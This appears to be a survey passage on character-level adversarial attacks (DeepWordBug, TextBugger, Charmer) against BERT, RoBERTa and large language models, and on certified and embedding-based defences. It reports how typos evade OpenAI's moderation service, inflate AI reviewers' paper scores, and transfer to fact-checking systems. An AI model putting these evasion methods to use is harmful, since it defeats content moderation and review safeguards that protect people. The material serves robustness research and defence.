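Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count single characters. For a convolutional network, they calculate the most that one edit could ever change the gap between the scores of two labels. The number of edits that can't change the label is then

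guaranteed edits = gap between the scores / largest change per edit, rounded down

If the top label leads by 2.4 and one edit can change that lead by at most 1, two edits cannot flip the label. Training limits each edit's effect to at most 1, so checking a text requires running the network only once.

On AG's News, the network classified 38.8% of texts correctly with a guarantee that no single edit would change the label, and 13.9% with a guarantee against any two edits. Swapping two letters, as in "stuipd", counts as two edits, so for about six texts in seven the method can't guarantee a correct label after one swap. The true accuracy under attack may be higher, because a label can be stable even when the method can't prove it.

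*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) counts edits by whole words instead, so a word with five typos counts as one edit, as does an added or deleted word. It builds on *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced the random deletion of parts of the input. CERT-ED makes many copies of a text, randomly deletes most of the words in each, classifies what is left and chooses the most common label.

Suppose the program deletes a random 90% of the words from each copy of a review, and the classifier labels 95% of the copies "negative". An attacker then changes five words in the review. All five are deleted in 59% of the copies (0.9⁵), so the attack doesn't affect those copies. At most 5% of all copies were labelled "positive" before the attack, so at least 54% are unaffected and still labelled "negative". That is a majority, so the review's label can't change. With six changed words, the same calculation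 gives 48%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The table shows results for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The last column gives the number of changed words that the guarantee covers for at least half of the texts.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without the defence | With the defence | Words deleted | Guaranteed word changes (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 |
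| IMDB reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 |
| Spam and ordinary emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 |

The deletion rate limits how many words the guarantee can cover. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the guarantee can't exceed three words at a rate of 80%, six at 90% or 13 at 95%. Deleting more words raises this limit but leaves less text to classify. At 95%, a 38-word news item would have about two words left. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the deletion rate instead of using the same one for all texts.

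A six-word guarantee is useful against spam, since DeepWordBug got its refinancing message past a different filter by misspelling only two words. The guarantee also covers inserted spaces, with "wea k" counting as two edits, one changed word and one added word. A two-word guarantee is too small for film reviews, where TextBugger changed about three words even against Amazon, one of the easiest services to fool. DeepWordBug's usual limit of 30 far exceeds all of these guarantees.

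A larger guarantee isn't always better for sentiment classification. The method doesn't distinguish a typo from a change of meaning, so a classifier with a guarantee of one word for "This film was not bad" would have to give the same label to "This film was bad". Huang and colleagues suggest that the defence may have lost the most accuracy on IMDB because sentiment depends on single words such as "not".

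The defence also takes a lot of computation. In the tests, the program classified 1,000 copies of each text to choose a label and 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. The program estimates the votes from a sample, so the guarantee holds with only 95% confidence.

### A cheaper defence tested on TextBugger

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, change the classifier itself, without corrected spelling, altered training texts or repeated votes. A model like BERT produces a vector for each fragment of a text. Their method, PuRe, finds the direction v that accounts for the largest share of these vectors and removes that part from each vector x:

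new x = x − (x · v)v

The model then trains as usual with this step included. The researchers suspect that attacks work mainly by pushing the vectors along a few dominant directions, so removing the strongest should make them less effective.

The tests of PuRe used TextAttack's version of TextBugger and ran the attack directly on the defended model. On film-review sentences, the success rate against BERT fell from 67.0% to 48.1%, and the average number of queries rose from 41 to 59. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 92.1% to 90.9%. PuRe lowered TextBugger's success rate on all six datasets in the main comparison, but the resulting rates ranged from 17% for separating opinions from facts to 80% for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. These figures cover replacement words as well as typos.

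PuRe was less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. Under attack, its accuracy on film-review sentences was 34.7% without the defence and 34.3% with it. Removing the three strongest directions instead of one raised this to 39.8%. Accuracy on ordinary texts was 93.5% without the defence, 91.4% with one direction removed and 91.2% with three. Wang and colleagues think that attacks on larger generative models spread their effect over several directions, so removing only one isn't enough.

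## The attacks rerun on BERT, RoBERTa and large language models

DeepWordBug worked on word-level models because almost any typo turned a word into the unknown token. BERT, RoBERTa and later large language models split unfamiliar words into fragments, so a typo no longer replaces the whole word with that token. The attacks still work on these models, but less often, and the choice of typo matters much more.

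### What BERT receives instead of "stupid"

The lowercase version of BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and fragments. Its tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of a word, then does the same with whatever is left. "Stupid" is in the vocabulary, so it stays whole, while "stuipd" becomes three pieces:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| stupid | stupid |
| stuipd | stu, ##ip, ##d |

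The hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word.

The three fragments together still spell "stuipd", whereas the unknown token would have discarded all the letters. But BERT receives each token as a vector, not as letters, and what it learned about "stupid" is tied mainly to the vector for the whole word. "Stu" by itself is usually a man's name, so the model has to combine the fragments with the words around them to recognise the insult. This should be easier for a model that saw many misspellings in training. Large language models learn from huge amounts of web text, while BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, where typos are rarer.

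BERT also splits different typos of a word into different fragments, and some mislead it more than others. About 280 strings of lowercase letters are one edit away from "awful", but TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug tries at most four typos per word.

Its ranking also suits BERT less well than word-level models. It scores each word by replacing it with the unknown token, as a typo would in a word-level model. BERT has an unknown token too, but an ordinary typo almost never produces it, so the score measures the effect of a change that the attack rarely makes.

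A typo changes both the letters and how the tokenizer splits them. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tests the two separately, splitting unchanged text in new ways in some runs and adding typos in others. Typos can also make the input longer. For example, "stuipd" takes three tokens, while "stupid" takes one. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) measures this effect on BERT and compares BERT with PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image and so needs no vocabulary.

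### Charmer: edit one character, then score again

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared DeepWordBug and TextBugger with Charmer, which they also used to test defences. Charmer ranks positions in the text, not words. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions for an edit, made up of the L characters and the L + 1 gaps before, between and after them.

Charmer tests each position by replacing a letter with a space, inserting a space between characters, or removing a space already there. After each test, it records how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds when this lead disappears.

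"Awful plot" has ten characters, including the space, and so 21 positions. With invented numbers, some of the tests might look like this:

| Position tested | Text sent | Lead of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| None | awful plot | 0.90 |
| The letter "f" | aw ul plot | 0.35 |
| The gap between "u" and "l" | awfu l plot | 0.42 |
| The space | awfulplot | 0.55 |
| The letter "o" | awful pl t | 0.81 |

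Charmer then takes the most promising positions, 20 by default, and tries a deletion and every character in its alphabet at each one. Suppose "awtul plot" lowers the lead to 0.15, the lowest of any version. Charmer keeps that edit and scores all the positions again, because the first edit may have changed which ones matter. Deleting the "l" from "plot" might now flip the label. DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank their words only once, before making any changes.

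This search takes many queries. With an alphabet of A characters, each edit needs up to

(2L + 1) + 20(A + 1)

queries. The film-review sentences in the test have about 214 positions on average. If the alphabet has 50 characters, one edit takes about 1,230 queries, or 20 minutes on a service that allows one query per second. Charmer-Fast, which tries characters only at the single best position, needs about 265. Both are more useful for finding out whether a damaging typo exists than for attacking a service that charges per call.

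The comparison used the first 1,000 texts of each test set. Charmer could make up to 20 edits in a news item and 10 in a film-review sentence. The table gives success rates and average edit distances. It also includes the search by Pruthi's group, which tries every typo its rules allow.

| Attack | AG's News, BERT | Edits | AG's News, RoBERTa | Edits | Film-review sentences, BERT | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
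| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 56.8% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 51.2% | 21.4 | 68.5% | 6.0 |
| Pruthi's search | 90.0% | 6.3 | 88.9% | 6.6 | 90.9% | 2.2 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.9% | 4.9 | 91.9% | 4.9 | 100% | 1.7 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 96.9% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 |

TextBugger's edit counts are high partly because it replaces whole words, and each replacement can count as several edits.

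On AG's News with BERT, Charmer took an average of 8.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.8 for DeepWordBug and 49.5 for Pruthi's search. The attacks ran on a fast graphics processor that can score many versions of a text at once, so these times understate how much the attacks differ in the number of queries they make.

### Weaker search explains most of the failures

Charmer's results suggest that the older attacks fail on BERT mostly because they don't find the typos that would fool it, rather than because BERT copes well with typos. For every 100 news items that BERT classified correctly, DeepWordBug failed on about 40. Charmer failed on only one or two, so a few well-chosen edits could have changed BERT's answer on nearly all of those 40.

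Charmer's looser rules might also explain part of its advantage over DeepWordBug, but better search must account for most of it on film-review sentences. Charmer can normally edit the same word repeatedly and add spaces or punctuation, while TextAttack's DeepWordBug changes each word at most once and leaves very common words alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer on undefended BERT under the five rules that the defences assume, which remove these freedoms and protect first and last letters too. It still succeeded on 96.7% of the sentences, with an average of 1.9 edits, compared with 81.4% for DeepWordBug, which had more freedom in where to put its typos.

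Pruthi's search tries every permitted typo, but it succeeded only 17.7% of the time on a task where BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question. DeepWordBug succeeded 71.6% of the time and Charmer 97.7%. The successful attacks by Pruthi's search averaged 1.6 edits on this task, so perhaps it couldn't make enough changes to flip the harder examples.

BERT seems somewhat harder to fool than the networks of 2018. In a test by TextAttack's developers, the library's version of DeepWordBug succeeded on 83.4% of AG's News texts against a recurrent network and 60.5% against BERT. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model more directly in *SEP-Attack*, attacking both on 500 texts from each collection with a limit of 100 queries per text.

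| Texts | DeepWordBug, recurrent network | DeepWordBug, BERT | TextBugger, recurrent network | TextBugger, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50.7% | 37.8% | 62.0% | 45.9% |
| AG's News | 44.1% | 23.5% | 50.7% | 27.6% |
| Yelp | 48.8% | 27.7% | 54.4% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 29.6% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 13.6% |

Both attacks did worse on BERT with all four kinds of text. TextBugger's results on Yelp look like a copying error, because the three numbers for BERT, the recurrent network and a convolutional network are the same as those for short film reviews, with two of them swapped. The IMDB results are also of little use for judging either model, because 100 queries aren't enough to score every word in an average review.

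BERT may resist better partly because of the fragments and partly because it was more accurate before the attack. On short film reviews it was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the recurrent network. A more accurate model often gives the correct label a larger lead, which the typos have to overcome however the tokenizer splits the words.

An arbitrary typo is less likely to change BERT's prediction than a word-level network's, so a quick search fails more often against BERT. But on these tasks, a thorough search almost always finds a few edits that work.

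### Attacks run directly on large language models

A large language model can serve as a classifier if its prompt asks for a label. The attacker then uses the model's next-token probabilities for the possible labels as confidence scores. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the attacks this way on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. They used Charmer-Fast and limited it to the most important tokens to save time.

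| Task | Model | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Charmer-Fast | Edits, Charmer-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | BERT | 81.4% | 68.5% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | Llama 2 | 50.8% | 41.9% | 95.5% | 2.6 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | BERT | 71.6% | 75.8% | 94.7% | 2.2 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | Llama 2 | 49.9% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 2.4 |
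| Does one sentence follow from another? | BERT | 65.7% | 74.1% | 89.6% | 1.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Llama 2 | 51.0% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 1.7 |

The attacks on Llama 2, a larger model, followed the same pattern as those on BERT. DeepWordBug succeeded less often, and the better search needed slightly more edits but still fooled the model on more than nine texts in ten.

In the 2026 test by Becker and colleagues, DeepWordBug succeeded about 70% of the time against omni-moderation, OpenAI's moderation service built on GPT-4o. The attack was direct and used the service's own scores. Becker and colleagues also judged ten of the altered texts by hand and found that eight were as hateful as the originals. If that share holds, a little over half of all the attacked texts evaded the service while staying equally hateful, but ten texts are too few for a precise estimate.

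The improvement over OpenAI's older moderation model may be smaller than it looks. Becker and colleagues found that the older model scored six of the 120 unaltered texts below the limit for hate. These texts could have added up to five percentage points to the attack's success rate on that model. Across the attacks in the study, success rates on the two models differed by only about five points on average.

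In a 2026 study, Liu and colleagues ran TextBugger directly on sentiment services from Alibaba and Google, using 100 Yelp reviews and up to 100 queries each. It succeeded on 56.5% of texts against Alibaba and 17.5% against Google. These rates would fit 52 successes out of 92 and 17 out of 97 if the study excluded reviews that the services had already misclassified.

The result against Google's service is far below the 70.1% that TextBugger achieved in 2018, but the two tests aren't comparable. A typical Yelp review has well over 100 words, so a program that scores every word, as TextAttack's does, can use up 100 queries before changing anything. The attack did much better against Alibaba under the same limit, so Google's service may well be harder to fool than Alibaba's.

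### Higher marks from an AI reviewer

If a model outputs a numerical rating, an attacker can use it as a score even if they can't see the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of AI reviewers. They asked four language models to rate research papers from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to raise the total.

Scoring every word of a paper would take thousands of queries, so the researchers first had the model write a review and looked for passages in the paper that shared wording with it. The attack changed words only in those passages and considered at most the 50 most important words. Like TextBugger's sentence ranking, this step narrows down the text before the attack examines single words.

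An attack counted as successful if the total rose by at least one point. These are DeepWordBug's results on 523 papers:

| Model | Success rate | Average rise in total | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 3.44 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 4.41 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 2.56 | 52 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91% | 3.55 | 55 |

On a second collection of 427 papers, the rates were between 81% and 92%. Graduate students had trouble telling which paper contained the edits unless they knew what to look for.

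These success rates probably overstate what the typos did. The maximum total is 80, so one extra point is a small change. The models also ran with some randomness (a temperature of 0.3), so the same paper can get different marks on different tries. An attack that scores dozens of versions and keeps the best will find a higher total even if the typos have no effect. If the total varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 50 tries would be about 3.4 points above the average, which is close to the rise for GPT-4o-mini.

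Lin and colleagues found that the rises were statistically significant, but their test compares the attacked score with the clean paper's score and doesn't correct for choosing the best of many tries. A better control would be to score the unaltered paper 50 times and keep its highest total. Another would be to score each finished attack several more times and average the new scores, since an author who submits an altered paper can't choose which run of the reviewer counts.

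### Texts altered on a smaller model first

An attacker who can't see a large model's scores can alter texts to fool a small model and hope that they also fool the large one. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested this on models that read a question and two long answers and pick the answer that people preferred. They first trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that can read much longer texts, which reached about 65% accuracy on this task. DeepWordBug then changed its choice on 25% of the test items. If the program skipped items that ModernBERT already got wrong, as TextAttack normally does, it succeeded on about 38% of the items it attacked.

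Jahan and colleagues gave the resulting texts to GPT-4o, and its accuracy fell from 69.4% on the original answers to about 62%. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so GPT-4o lost over a third of its advantage over guessing. The paper's table lists relative drops of 10.7% for accuracy and up to 11.1% for other measures, while its prose gives the drop as 9–10%.

Some of this loss may not be due to mistakes by GPT-4o. The correct choice is the answer that people preferred before the attack added typos. If two answers are almost equally good, a person might reasonably change their mind after one of them is misspelled. The sentiment tests avoid this problem because misspellings don't change whether a text is positive or negative.

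The typos may also have harmed GPT-4o simply because they were typos, whether or not ModernBERT had picked out the right words. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added single-character typos to words in the prompts of a broad language-understanding test, without ranking the words first. With typos in only 5% of words, accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | Without typos | With typos | Relative drop |
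|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 5% |

GPT-4o mini's relative drop is close to GPT-4o's in the answer-judging study. This similarity shows why that study needed a comparison with random typos, though it doesn't prove that the ranking was useless, because the models and tasks differ. Without that comparison, the study's result is weak evidence that an attacker can use a small model to find the words that matter to a large one.

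GPT-5-thinking-nano writes out its reasoning before it answers, and most of this reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. Its error rate still rose from about 9% to 14%, so detecting a typo didn't always prevent a mistake. It lost less accuracy than the two older models, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger still. None of the attacks described here targeted those leading models, so the reported success rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

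Transferred attacks succeeded far less often in a test on fact-checking systems. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) altered political claims to fool a RoBERTa classifier, then gave them to systems that search for evidence before judging whether a claim is true. Against the three targets that used modern language models, DeepWordBug succeeded on at most 2.0% of claims and TextBugger on at most 2.8%. Against Perplexity, which searches the web as it answers, DeepWordBug's success rate was 0.2% and TextBugger's was zero.

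The test's rules strongly disadvantaged misspelling attacks. Each attack could query the RoBERTa model only ten times, too few to score every word of a typical claim of about 100 characters. Each altered claim also had to pass a check for grammar and readability, which a conspicuous typo could easily fail. Even without these limits, transfer might be difficult, because a typo that misleads RoBERTa about a claim may not stop a search engine from finding the right evidence.

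Bethany and colleagues fooled the systems much more often, under the same checks, by having GPT-4o rewrite whole claims. Their attack queried each target directly, up to ten times, and learned only whether it judged the claim true or false. It succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against the three modern systems. A version that never revised its instructions to GPT-4o still succeeded on 15% to 36%. Direct access to the target explains some of the advantage over the transferred typos, but rewriting also let the attacker change a claim's wording throughout without leaving misspellings for the grammar check to reject.
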